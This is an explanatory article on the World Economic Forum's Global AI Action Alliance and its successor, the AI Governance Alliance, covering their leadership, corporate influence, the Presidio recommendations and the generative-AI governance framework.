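# The World Economic Forum's Global AI Action Alliance and AI Governance Alliance

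## What was the Global AI Action Alliance, and where did it come from?

The Global AI Action Alliance (GAIA) was a coalition of companies, governments, non-profit groups and academics that the World Economic Forum launched on 28 January 2021. It aimed to get organisations to put ethical principles for artificial intelligence into practice. It was the first of the Forum's two AI alliances. The second began in June 2023 as the AI Governance Alliance and is now called the AI Global Alliance. Both names are abbreviated AIGA.

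The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva, with offices in five other cities, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). Klaus Schwab founded it in 1971, and most people know it for its annual meeting in the Alpine resort of Davos, attended by heads of state and chief executives. Schwab no longer runs it. Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche became interim co-chairs in August 2025, Swissinfo reported. In December 2026 the board voted to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who will start in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

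The World Economic Forum's money comes largely from participating organisations. Its *Financial statements* (2026) list income from membership, partnership and registration, along with donations, which a donor may restrict to a single project. Most members and partners are large companies.

The Forum calls its way of working "multistakeholder", meaning that it brings companies, governments, academics and civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups) into one process instead of leaving it to states alone. Nobody has to follow the results. The Forum is a Swiss foundation, so it cannot pass laws or fine anyone, and taking part in a project does not commit a member to its conclusions. A disclaimer in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) warns that the findings need not represent the views of the Forum, or of all its members and partners. A Forum report on AI therefore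 has an effect only if a ministry or company decides to use it.

### The Centre and the Council

The Forum's AI work grew out of an office in San Francisco. *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (World Economic Forum, 2016) announced a centre for discussing how to govern new technology, close to the companies building it. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution opened on 24 March 2017. Cheney (2017) reported in *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'*, for the development news site Devex, that speakers at the opening wanted to move "from talking to doing". The "fourth industrial revolution" is Schwab's name for a wave of technical change that builds on the digital one. Schwab expected it to raise incomes around the world, but also said, in a passage Devex quoted, that it could increase inequality by disrupting labour markets.

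Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister and former judge, led the Centre's work on AI. According to a biography on the World Economic Forum website, she became the world's first chief AI ethics officer in 2014 and was part of the group that met at Asilomar, California, to draft an early set of AI principles. At the Forum, she wrote about how governments should buy AI, bias and misuse in facial recognition, chatbots during the pandemic, and toys that watch and listen to children. She has since left the Forum.

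At Davos on 23 January 2019, the Forum announced an AI council of senior figures to oversee this work. Its co-chairs were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who ran the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes “A.I. Council”* listed then British prime minister Theresa May, ministers from Canada and South Africa, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the members.

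By the time the Global AI Council first met, in San Francisco in May, the Forum had set up five other councils for fields such as drones, blockchain and precision medicine. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches Global AI Council to address governance gaps* reports that the Forum gave the press a different selection of the AI council's members. That selection included IBM, the Canadian start-up Element AI, the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology) and ministers from Britain, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates.

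The choice of an American and a Chinese co-chair fitted the Council's purpose. According to ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Launches Councils on AI, IoT, More*, the Forum hoped to find common ground on AI between the United States, China and other countries, when many people, as Michael Sellitto of Stanford University put it, saw the technology as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition. Governments were also working on this among themselves, and in the week before the Council met, 42 countries had signed up to AI principles drafted at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Forum's councils had a looser task, which CADE's *The World Economic Forum creates six technology policy councils* described as agreeing on what good policy is and giving regulators strategic guidance.

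### Guidelines for governments that buy AI

In one project from these years that went well beyond discussion, the Centre wrote guidelines for governments buying AI products, and Britain agreed to try them. Governments buy a lot of software, and an official choosing between two AI products may not know what to ask the sellers about the data behind them or the errors they make.

The World Economic Forum (2020) said in a press release of 8 June 2020 that its staff had drawn up the guidelines over about a year with the British government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software companies Salesforce and Splunk. Fifteen other countries took part, as did more than 150 people from government, universities, civil society and business. The team interviewed procurement officials and held workshops with them. The resulting toolkit, Procurement in a Box, gives advice on purchasing, assessing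 risk, and drafting and evaluating proposals.

British officials then used the guidelines in procurement with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Food Standards Agency. The team held workshops elsewhere, including at the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, to find out whether commercial staff could apply the guidelines. The government revised them based on this testing and wrote step-by-step documents for its departments. NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital technology in the English health service, also adopted the guidelines.

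A smaller trial took place in Dubai, where the water and electricity authority already had a chatbot for its customers and wanted another to answer its executives' questions about data. The Forum and its affiliated centre in the United Arab Emirates helped the authority develop and review a proposal for the new chatbot, and lessons from the exercise went into the workbook.

This is decent evidence that the guidelines reached people who could use them, since the Forum named the departments and said what each had done. It is much weaker evidence that the guidelines did any good. The Forum published no comparison of purchases made with and without them, and it named no product that an official had turned down because of them. Deloitte, which helped write the guidelines, described itself in the release as an AI adviser to governments, so a firm with business in the field helped write the advice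 to buyers. Company influence is a standing criticism of the Forum. Firth-Butterfield said "We moved from guidelines to practical tools", but added that this was "still just a start" and that the next job was to take the tools to more countries.

### Many principles, few tools

In May 2020, a month before that release, the Global AI Council endorsed an "accelerator": a body that would pick out promising projects in ethical AI and help them to spread. The argument for it was that the world already had plenty of principles. By the time the accelerator opened, as GAIA, the Forum counted more than 175 organisations that had proposed ethical principles for AI. The press release, which Finextra's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI* reproduces, welcomed this growth but complained that it had caused fragmentation, and called for practical tools. AIwire's *World Economic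 Forum Tackling Ethical AI* (2021) took up the organisers' phrase for the problem, an "implementation gap". (AIwire also credited the Forum with 175 principles of its own, which is a misreading: the number refers to organisations.)

Such a gap can open when a principle doesn't specify how to apply it. A bank that adopts the principle that its AI must be fair, for example, still has to decide which groups of customers to compare, how large a difference in loan approvals is too large, who will check, and what happens to a system that fails. Another bank can adopt the same principle just as sincerely and answer all of those questions differently. The procurement guidelines had narrowed the gap for one kind of decision by telling officials what to do at each step.

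The diagnosis assumes that organisations want to behave well and lack only the means. That was probably true of a British department that had volunteered for a trial, but a toolkit won't solve the problem of a company that earns money from a system it suspects of bias. Some tools also existed by then, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, which helps developers look for bias in their systems. An accelerator could make such tools better known, but it couldn't make anyone use them.

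### The launch

The World Economic Forum launched GAIA during the Davos Agenda, an online event. *Supplemental Information* (2021), the Forum's fact sheet for journalists, described GAIA as a "collaboration platform and project accelerator" with over 100 members: companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics. Members were to learn from one another, pilot new approaches to ethical AI, spread the ones that worked and act together on new problems.

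The co-chairs of the Alliance's steering committee were Arvind Krishna, chairman and chief executive of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a $1.4 billion philanthropy that funds work on data and AI. Henrietta Fore, the head of UNICEF, was also a member. VentureBeat reported that the committee included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Burrow gave organised labour a seat on the committee, whereas the published member lists of the 2019 Council show no labour representative.

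The co-chairs gave different reasons for taking part. Devex's *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* reported from the launch that Krishna saw people's lack of trust in AI as the obstacle to its economic promise. Krishna wanted governments to regulate AI lightly where the risk was low and more heavily where it was high, saying "You can't regulate with a blunt hammer". Dhar worried that academics, technologists and policymakers made the decisions about AI while everyone else lived with the results. Dhar said the technology was in too few hands, though not necessarily the wrong ones. Dhar did not see GAIA as a way to police the industry, and told VentureBeat that the foundation preferred creating "spaces for shared decision making, rather than corralling the behavior of tech companies".

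Four non-profits were to support the projects: AI Global, the Institute of AI, AI and You, and EqualAI. The first list of topics was long for a new body:

- teaching leaders in government and industry about AI's risks and benefits
- helping legislators in different countries to learn from each other
- responsible design and use of products
- a certification mark for responsible AI systems
- finding and reducing bias
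- bringing in groups that AI had served badly
- AI in the courts, as a means of widening access to justice
- AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030
- preparing citizens for a future with AI

Most of these are broad causes, and it would be hard to say when any of them was finished. The certification mark is the exception, because anyone can check whether buyers have a mark to look for.

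Alongside GAIA's launch, the McGovern Foundation announced its own $40 million programme of grants for data science and AI for the public good. The grants were for non-profits working on the environment, health, economic opportunity, technical education and a more inclusive technology workforce. VentureBeat reported that GAIA's share was $500,000, a little over one per cent. That could pay for a few staff and some meetings but not for serious work on nine topics, so the projects would have depended on what members and the supporting non-profits contributed.

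IBM promised to "open source" its approach to AI ethics through the alliance, borrowing the term for software code published for anybody to use. It offered organisations that engaged with the alliance an account of how it applied AI ethics across a global company, the structure it used to review its own uses of data and technology, and help from its consultants. An internal AI Ethics Board guided IBM's decisions about those uses. IBM did not say in its press brief whether it would charge for the consultants' time.

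### What GAIA did

At the launch, Dhar told Devex that one measure of success would be concrete projects coming out of the collaboration within the first year. There were also plans for a youth council on AI and for joint work with the Global Partnership on AI, which governments had set up.

There is little public record of what followed. The Institute of AI announced in *IoAI announces collaboration with WEF on Global AI Action Alliance* that it would help legislators understand the technology, but that was a statement of intent from the day of the launch. There is no clear sign that the youth council ever met or that any organisation took up IBM's offer, and no published tool can be credited to GAIA with confidence. Its members may well have learned from each other in private, which was part of the plan and would leave little trace.

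Other groups at the Forum were working on the same topics, so their output can look like GAIA's. For example, the Forum, AI Global and the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto formed a working group to develop a certification programme, with ways to measure fairness, bias and how well a system's decisions can be explained. Certification was also on GAIA's list, and AI Global was one of GAIA's four supporting non-profits. But the working group was part of the Forum's general programme on AI and machine learning, according to Digital Watch's *Multistakeholder working group created to advance ethical and responsible AI*.

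The clearest later trace of GAIA is in *A Blueprint for Equity and Inclusion in AI*, which the Forum published on 29 June 2022. It addresses bias and inclusion, both of which were on GAIA's list. The Blueprint sets out where bias and exclusion can enter at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, and what the people responsible for that stage can do about them. It also covers the wider setting in which companies and governments make decisions about AI.

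However, the Blueprint was the work of the Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity, one of the expert groups that the Forum convenes on particular subjects. According to the Forum's press release (World Economic Forum, 2022), the council spent ten months on the Blueprint, met monthly, held anonymous interviews and ran a workshop with GAIA members. The release quoted Susan Gonzales, who founded AI and You, as one of the Blueprint's creators, so GAIA's circle and the council's overlapped. Still, the workshop only makes GAIA's members contributors to the council's report.

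GAIA seems to have fallen short of Dhar's test, and the procurement guidelines that came before it have a better-documented history of use than anything it did. The lack of money may be part of the reason. It may also have mattered that the Forum already had a programme, a council and a staff for AI, which left no obvious job for GAIA's members.

AIGA has published far more. The World Economic Forum's page for its AI Global Alliance lists five reports from March to June 2026 alone.

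## Who leads the AI Governance Alliance, and how does it work?

The Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance on 15 June 2023 to work on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. In its launch statement, the World Economic Forum (2023) said the main goal was to produce practical recommendations for designing, developing and deploying these systems responsibly. The Forum gave the alliance three areas of work: safe systems and technologies, sustainable applications and transformation, and resilient governance and regulation.

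Jeremy Jurgens explained those vague titles in *We must come together to ensure an AI future*. Jurgens ran the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which supported the new alliance. The work on safe systems would cover shared terminology, benchmarks, traceability and evaluation methods. Under applications, the alliance would help business and government leaders use generative AI well and limit its risks. Under governance, it would work with policymakers on ethical frameworks and regulation, in the hope that countries would reach a shared understanding of responsible AI.

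### Did it replace GAIA?

AIGA looks like GAIA's successor, though the Forum did not introduce it as one. The launch statement traced the new alliance to the Forum's April 2023 summit on generative AI and did not mention GAIA. It said the initiative "expands on the existing framework", which could refer to GAIA, but did not specify the framework. That November, the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) called the April event "inaugural", so it counted from that event rather than from 2021.

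The Forum does not seem to have announced GAIA's end. The section on the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in its *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) covers facial recognition, AI in factories and the April summit, but not GAIA. This is weak evidence that GAIA had closed, because the section also omits AIGA, which had launched before the report came out.

Still, the same Centre ran both alliances, and each steering committee included a senior IBM figure. Arvind Krishna had co-chaired GAIA's, and Gary Cohn, the company's vice-chairman, joined AIGA's. GAIA had probably faded by 2023, and the Forum probably preferred to start afresh once generative AI was drawing wide attention. AIGA took over GAIA's subject and its place in the organisation, but there is no sign that it took over any of GAIA's projects.

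### From Firth-Butterfield to Li

Kay Firth-Butterfield, the head of the Forum's AI work, moved at around the same time to run the Centre for Trustworthy Technology in Austin, Texas. The Forum had announced the centre in January 2023 as a non-profit that would promote the responsible production and use of new technology. Deloitte (2023), which had helped to write the procurement guidelines, was a founding sponsor. In a lecture in late June 2023, *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy*, Firth-Butterfield gave her job as executive director of the centre, so she had moved within about two weeks of AIGA's launch, if not before.

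The Austin centre was a Forum affiliate, so she still had a link to the Forum. By May 2024 she was chief executive of Good Tech Advisory, according to the Financial Remedies Journal's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* (2024). She still held that post in 2026.

Cathy Li took over AI at the Forum. She had joined in 2018 from the advertising group WPP, where she was a partner in its media-buying arm, GroupM. At WPP she had worked on digital strategy, data and financial communications in London, New York and Beijing. By January 2024 she was head of "AI, Data and Metaverse". She now heads the Centre for AI Excellence, the Forum's current AI department, and oversees AIGA. She still held that post in late November 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*.

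Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer, wrote about bias and surveillance, while Li writes more about who gets to use AI. In an article on AIGA's first papers, Li (2024) called on the alliance's partners to address the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to technology. In *How can we take AI to the edge of possibility?*, Li and Caruana Galizia (2025) argued that the world was making too little use of AI and that unequal access would widen the divide.

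Li does want rules for AI, and told IT-Online in January 2025 that its benefits depend on "informed, adaptable, and responsible policy-making". At the end of that year, she wrote in *From experimentation to infrastructure* that governance had lagged behind adoption, and described energy, safety and equity as constraints on AI's next phase of growth. Her case for governance is largely that AI will spread further, and benefit more people, if it is well governed. Someone who thought that certain uses of AI should not spread at all would argue for it on different grounds.

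### A new name and a new centre

The Forum appears, from its web pages, to have changed both the alliance's name and the department that runs it in the second half of 2025. Its 2024–2025 annual report, which covers the period up to 30 June 2025, still lists a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution under Jurgens. In September, Li's biography on the Forum's Japanese site placed her at the Centre for AI Excellence but still used the name AI Governance Alliance. By December, her biography on the Chinese site used "AI Global Alliance". These dates are approximate because the Forum does not update all its sites at once.

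The World Economic Forum does not seem to have given a reason for dropping "Governance" from the alliance's name. Its history page, *About the AI Global Alliance*, uses the new name even for the launch in June 2023. The change fits the alliance's work, which has spread well beyond governance.

The World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence* sets out three aims for the department: speeding up the adoption of AI, preparing countries for it, and promoting trustworthy technology and effective governance. The Centre counts more than 200 business partners, more than 20 governments and more than 70 start-ups and other innovators. Besides AIGA, it runs projects on combining new technologies, on online harms and on digital public infrastructure. (It is easy to confuse with the European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris, a separate body that the World Economic Forum (2025) announced with the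 technology event VivaTech in February 2025.)

AIGA itself now has seven workstreams, according to the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives*:

- AI Transformation of Industries, on adopting AI sector by sector
- MINDS, which gives recognition to organisations for AI projects that have produced results
- AI-First Enterprises, on companies that organise their operations around AI
- AI and Energy Impact, on AI's demand for power and its use in saving power
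- AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration, on infrastructure, data and investment across borders
- Frontier AI Systems and Technologies, where chief science officers and AI producers work on technical guardrails, meaning measures to prevent or limit harm
- Resilient AI Governance and Regulation, for policymakers and regulators

Only the last two are mainly about keeping AI safe or governing it, compared with two of the three areas in 2023. The Forum has kept its work on safety and regulation but has added much more on adopting AI and profiting from it.

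Membership has grown too, but it's unclear by how much. In an article from around November 2023, the World Economic Forum put it at over 200 people. The alliance's home page now gives more than 1,200 individual members and more than 600 organisations, while its history page gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations. One of the pages may be out of date, or the Forum may be counting different things. The figures also don't show how involved each member is.

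### The steering committee

In 2023 the Forum announced a steering committee of ten people, all named in Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee*. By November 2026 the committee had 15 people, listed in the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*.

| | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Kent Walker (Google), Nick Clegg (Meta), Gary Cohn (IBM), Durga Malladi (Qualcomm), Andrew Ng (Landing AI) | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Kent Walker (Google), Thomas Kurian (Google Cloud), Joel Kaplan (Meta), Anna Makanju (OpenAI), Gary Cohn (IBM), Durga Malladi (Qualcomm), Sebastian Niles (Salesforce), Orit Gadiesh (Bain & Company), Andrew Ng (DeepLearning.AI) |
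| Ministers | Omar Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda) | Omar Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Josephine Teo (Singapore) |
| Academics | Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Lynne Parker (Tennessee) | Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Sadie Creese (Oxford) |

The affiliations are as the Forum lists them and may not all be current, since one page gives Cohn two different titles. Eight of the original ten remain. Clegg and Parker have left, and Kaplan now holds the Meta seat. Five of the seven newcomers come from companies, which raises the companies' share from six in ten to two in three. Google has two seats.

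No trade union, consumer group or campaign group has a seat. GAIA's committee had included the general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, as well as UNICEF, the OECD and UNESCO. It is odd to leave out unions, because Jurgens listed job losses among the risks of generative AI when introducing AIGA.

The committee's members "advise on and review the outputs of the Alliance", so they can comment on what AIGA publishes. The Forum does not say there whether they vote, whether they can block a publication, or what happens when a member objects to a draft. It also describes the committee's organisations as "pioneering AI inventions", which fits OpenAI much better than the government of Rwanda.

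### How much say do companies have?

Critics such as Harris Gleckman objected to this sort of arrangement long before AIGA existed. Gleckman wrote a guide to the Global Redesign Initiative, the Forum's plan from around 2010 to give multistakeholder groups a larger role in world affairs. In his openDemocracy essay *Multi-stakeholder governance*, he notes that governments negotiating a treaty have rules about who may vote and who speaks for whom, while multistakeholder groups have none. The organiser of such a group decides which kinds of people to invite, picks them, and tends to leave out those who would be awkward or who stand to lose from the result.

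The members are also unequal, since a large company can spend far more on taking part than a charity can. The group defines the problem it will work on, and Gleckman warns that leading companies can have it defined very narrowly, or in a way that makes a market solution look best. Much of the discussion is confidential, and no member has to act on the outcome.

Some of this describes AIGA well. The committee has no member whose job is to represent workers or consumers, and AIGA's workstreams are roughly what one would expect from companies that sell AI or want to use it. But Gleckman worries most that such groups will take over decisions from governments. Gleckman distinguishes this from consultation, in which a group only offers governments its knowledge. AIGA is much closer to consultation, since a ministry can ignore its advice. The concern is more serious if a ministry has few experts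 of its own and copies the advice because it has no other guidance.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of "capture", in which regulation comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. Two could apply to a body like AIGA. In "standard setting in consortia", a group of firms dictates practices without involving others who have a stake in them. In "ethics washing", a company poses as a guardian of ethics without taking meaningful action.

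Neither label fits AIGA neatly. It has ministers and academics on its committee and cannot dictate anything. Whether it is ethics washing depends on what its members do after they sign up. Applying the labels also takes some judgement. When pairs of researchers used the list on 100 news articles, they initially picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and settled the rest by discussion.

The consultancies raise a more specific problem because the Forum relies on them as "knowledge partners" to help research and write its reports. According to the Technical University of Munich, which has a professor in the alliance, the Forum led AIGA with IBM and Accenture as knowledge partners. Accenture, which sells advice to companies adopting AI, is named on the cover of the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), one of the alliance's first papers. IBM sells AI systems, and while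 it was helping to lead the work, IBM's Cohn was also on the committee that reviews the results.

These firms have knowledge the Forum can use, because their staff have seen AI projects succeed and fail at many companies. But they also earn more when a reader adopts AI, or sets up an elaborate system to oversee it, than when a reader does neither. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but it is a reason to want a reviewer without the same interest, and most of the committee's members come from companies with products or services to sell.

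Nobody at the Forum seems to have answered Gleckman about AIGA specifically, but the alliance's supporters gave their reasons for it in 2023. Jurgens called the efforts of governments and international bodies promising but said that "alone they are not enough", because generative AI was developing so fast and reaching so far. Smith said the alliance would help people work out how to govern AI "at the pace of technological change". Clegg contrasted it with developing AI behind closed doors in Silicon Valley. Their shared argument is that rules written without the developers would be slow and ill-informed.

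Ingabire said Rwanda joined so that it and its region would not have to "play catch up" on AI governance, a reason that has nothing to do with the companies' interests. This seems to me the most persuasive reply, because a small country has few other chances to question senior people from Google, Microsoft and Meta in one place.

The argument about speed has not held up well. Governments can be slow to pass laws, but in this case they produced guidance sooner than the alliance did. AIGA published its first papers in January 2024, seven months after it began. By then the G7 countries had agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, the UN had announced an advisory body, and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety. The Forum mentioned all three in an article from around November 2023. AIGA's longer report on governance came out in October 2024.

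The argument about expertise is better, because a regulator who wants to know what guardrails can and can't stop will have to ask the people who build them. But regulators can ask developers for evidence and then decide for themselves, and the need for technical knowledge doesn't justify giving companies two-thirds of the seats or unions none. Several of the company members are policy or legal executives, not engineers.

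Critics have shown that companies are well placed to influence AIGA, but not that they have distorted its advice. There is no public example of a committee member getting a recommendation weakened, but comments on drafts are usually private, so this could have happened without becoming known. Birhane and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Companies had more reason to contest that code, because it supports a binding law. I expect them to influence which subjects AIGA takes up more than they soften its wording.

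The Forum could easily address part of the criticism by giving a union and a consumer group seats on the committee and publishing members' comments on drafts. Seats alone might not change much. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found that campaigners and academics had more ways to take part in the 2026 AI summit in India than before, but still had little influence over government decisions.

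## What did the alliance recommend for generative AI in 2023 and 2024?

The alliance's advice on generative AI started at a summit held from 26 to 28 April 2023, before the alliance existed. The Forum hosted more than 100 people at its Centre in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, in partnership with AI Commons, a non-profit backed by AI practitioners, academics and NGOs. According to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the four co-chairs came from IBM, LinkedIn, AI Commons and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

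The participants agreed on 30 recommendations. The Forum published them in *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (World Economic Forum, 2023) on 14 June 2023, the day before it launched the AI Governance Alliance. According to Li's *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, the alliance grew out of these recommendations.

### The Presidio Recommendations

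Sixteen of the recommendations concern how companies develop and release generative AI. Five concern open research and international cooperation, and nine concern social effects, such as those on jobs and education. They include these:

- People online should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and AI providers should develop ways to tell them.
- Companies that develop AI-generated content should trace how it came about and document its origin.
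- Policymakers and businesses should review AI products step by step, before and after launch, much as others do with new medicines and cars. An independent auditor or international agency should oversee the reviews.
- Developers and researchers should share code, models, datasets and tests in an open registry.
- Governments and companies should provide money, training and expertise to make AI more accessible in developing countries.

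Anyone can check the disclosure rule by opening a company's chat window and looking for a notice. The review process is the most demanding of the 30 recommendations. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted its trials, so a true equivalent for AI would let someone keep a product off the market. But the Forum did not specify which products would need a review, what would count as failing, or which agency would be in charge.

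Many of the other recommendations are too vague to check, such as the one that society should "foster diverse modes of thinking". None of the 30 has a deadline or names an organisation that has to act, perhaps because over 100 people had to agree on them in three days.

### The argument over open models

In November 2023, more than 200 people met in San Francisco for the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Summit. The Forum reported that they called for an international framework for governing AI, with harmonised standards and regulations that could adapt to new technology. They also wanted better access to data, computing power and training for countries that could not yet build their own models. The Forum reported no agreed position on open-source models, only a need for clear definitions and careful thought about the benefits and risks.

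The disagreement is about whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In a panel discussion transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *State of Generative AI* (2023), Andrew Ng of DeepLearning.AI said he had spent much of the year trying to persuade governments not to outlaw open-source software or make it impractical. He wanted governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying technology. He thought burdensome rules on models would protect big companies from smaller rivals.

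Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, rejected a simple choice between open and closed models. Her lab was about to publish the weights of a multilingual model, but she pointed out that the lab could no longer track where people used the model once it was published. Pilar Manchón of Google agreed that the real decision was what to release, when, and with how much control. She also doubted that lawmakers could keep up with millions of applications, which is a serious problem for Ng's proposal. Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services thought that open models both added to the risks and helped researchers understand them.

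Participants also disagreed about which harms to tackle first. In another session, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *The New Age of Governance of Gen AI* (2023), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, stressed existing harms, including biased hiring software and deepfakes. David Robinson of OpenAI wanted work on both these harms and more distant dangers, such as losing control of systems smarter than people.

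### The Presidio AI Framework

The Forum released three briefing papers at Davos on 18 January 2024, one from each of the alliance's working groups. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a collaboration with IBM Consulting, is the most technical of the three. Hooker, Manchón and Hallinan belonged to the working group that commented on drafts.

The framework covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other organisations adapt. An organisation that adapts one usually had no part in designing it, and may not know what its developer tested. The Forum therefore divided a model's life cycle into phases and set out who does what in each. A "model creator" builds the model and an "adapter" tailors it to a task. A "model user" works with it through the creator's interface, while an "application user" uses it inside another product.

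| Phase | What happens | Who acts | Main guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Choosing data, which may be public, private or copyrighted | Creator | None highlighted |
| Building | Design, training, fine-tuning, validation, audit and approval | Creator | Red teaming; learning from human feedback |
| Release | Deciding how much access to give others | Creator | Documentation; limits on use |
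| Adaptation | Assessing the task and its risks, choosing a model, tailoring and testing it | Adapter | Monitoring for drift; watermarking |
| Integration | Building the adapted model into an application | No separate role for the application's builder | None highlighted |
| Direct use | Prompting the model through the creator's interface | Model user | Those from building and release |

The gap at integration matters because application builders make some of the most important safety decisions, such as whether a person must approve the model's output before it takes effect. The Forum put specific applications outside the paper's scope.

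For the release phase, the Forum replaced the choice between open and closed with a scale of five levels. Only the creator has access to a fully closed model. People can use a hosted model on the creator's site, and an API lets other companies' software send requests to it. The creator releases some components of a downloadable model and all components of a fully open one. A creator that hosts its model can block answers to sensitive questions and track use, but users can get around the guardrails of a downloadable model without the creator necessarily knowing. Full openness allows the most outside scrutiny and carries the highest risk of misuse. Hooker and Manchón had made a similar argument in November. The Forum did not recommend a level.

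Guardrails can be technical, such as an automatic filter, or procedural, such as a rule for staff. In the building phase, red teams attack the model to find its weaknesses. They try to get past its safety rules and look for leaks of personal information, toxic content and hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). Red teams are better at finding known kinds of failure than new ones.

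The Forum also recommends reinforcement learning from human feedback at this stage. People rate the model's answers, and the creator trains a second model to predict those ratings and uses it to adjust the first. This can introduce new biases. Language models can do some of the attacking and rating, which saves time but may introduce weaknesses that nobody has identified.

When releasing a model, the creator should document its data, design and limits, though the creator may want to keep some of this secret. It can restrict use through licences, filters and tracking. An adapter should then watch for drift, where the model's results move away from what the adapter expects as data and circumstances change. The adapter may also watermark the output with a hidden pattern that software can detect, although people can remove the watermark or paraphrase the text.

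### The case for earlier checks

The Forum wants organisations to put guardrails in place at the earliest point where they can work well. Software engineers call this "shifting left", because project timelines run from left to right. While building a model, creators would do work they might otherwise leave until release. At release, they would add guardrails and documentation instead of leaving problems to adapters and users. Adapters would deal with the risks of a particular task before the model went into an application.

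The main argument is that fixing a model late is expensive. For example, people in some countries can demand that a company delete their personal information. If a model has already learned it, the creator may have to retrain the model, and adapters will struggle to stop the information from surfacing. Leaving the information out of the training data is much easier. The Forum gave no figures for the savings, but the reasoning is sound for this kind of problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes a similar case for the most advanced models and proposes research into removing dangerous material, such as work on synthesising pathogens, from training data.

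Early checks have limits, though, because a creator can't test for every use that adapters will think of. Hallinan told the November summit that he could say how safe was safe enough for one narrow use, but not for a model that can do anything. Creators also pay for the early checks, while much of the benefit goes to other companies. The Forum responds that creators who act early reduce their own legal and reputational risks.

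### An illustration: a hospital adapts a model

To illustrate with an example that isn't from the paper, suppose a hospital wants software that drafts a summary of each patient's stay from the doctors' notes. It chooses a model that a technology company built, so the company is the creator and the hospital is the adapter. The doctors are application users because they will use the model only through the hospital's records system.

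The company first checks whether its training data contains medical records and whether it has permission to use them. While building the model, it has a red team try to make the model reveal personal details and invent diagnoses. It releases the model through an API and states in the documentation that it has tested the model's summaries in English but not its calculations of drug doses. The licence forbids using the model for diagnosis without a doctor.

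The hospital reads the documents and decides to leave doses out. It sets the model up to retrieve the patient's record before writing, then compares the model's drafts for several hundred old cases with the summaries doctors wrote. After launch, it keeps measuring errors. If a new form for doctors' notes causes more errors, staff pause the software and correct it.

Suppose the model sometimes invents allergies. If the company discovers this during building, it can fix the problem once for all its customers, whereas if a doctor discovers it on a ward, every hospital using the model has to look for the same fault. But the company would probably not discover that the model misreads an abbreviation that only this hospital uses, so the hospital's own tests are still essential.

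The framework would give the hospital good questions to ask its supplier, and anyone can check whether a creator has published documentation and licence terms. But the framework does not specify how many invented allergies are too many, how many cases to test, or when to abandon the project, so two hospitals could follow it and accept very different levels of risk. Patients have no role in it unless they use the software themselves. The Forum promised a checklist for putting the framework into practice, but there is no clear sign that it was published.

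### Advice for businesses

The second January paper, the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024), is for organisations deciding what to do with the technology. It advises them to pass each proposed use through three "evaluation gates":

- Business impact: does the use serve the organisation's goals, and is generative AI the best tool for it?
- Operational readiness: does the organisation have suitable data, skilled staff, computing power, security and human feedback?
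- Investment strategy: should it build, buy or adapt a model, can it reuse the work elsewhere, and can it comply with the law?

Organisations often start with small, simple uses and expand those that prove valuable. The Forum calls an ethics council "indispensable for any organization", though small organisations may rely on an outside council. The Forum also wants personnel managers involved from the start, partly because generative AI threatens clerical jobs, which women have traditionally held.

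An outsider could check whether a company has an ethics council or can trace its data, but the gates have no scores or minimum standards, so a keen manager could get almost anything through them. The order is also odd, because the gates cover security and compliance, but the Forum has organisations weigh job losses, hallucinations and energy use after they have selected a project. This fits badly with the companion paper's advice to deal with risks early.

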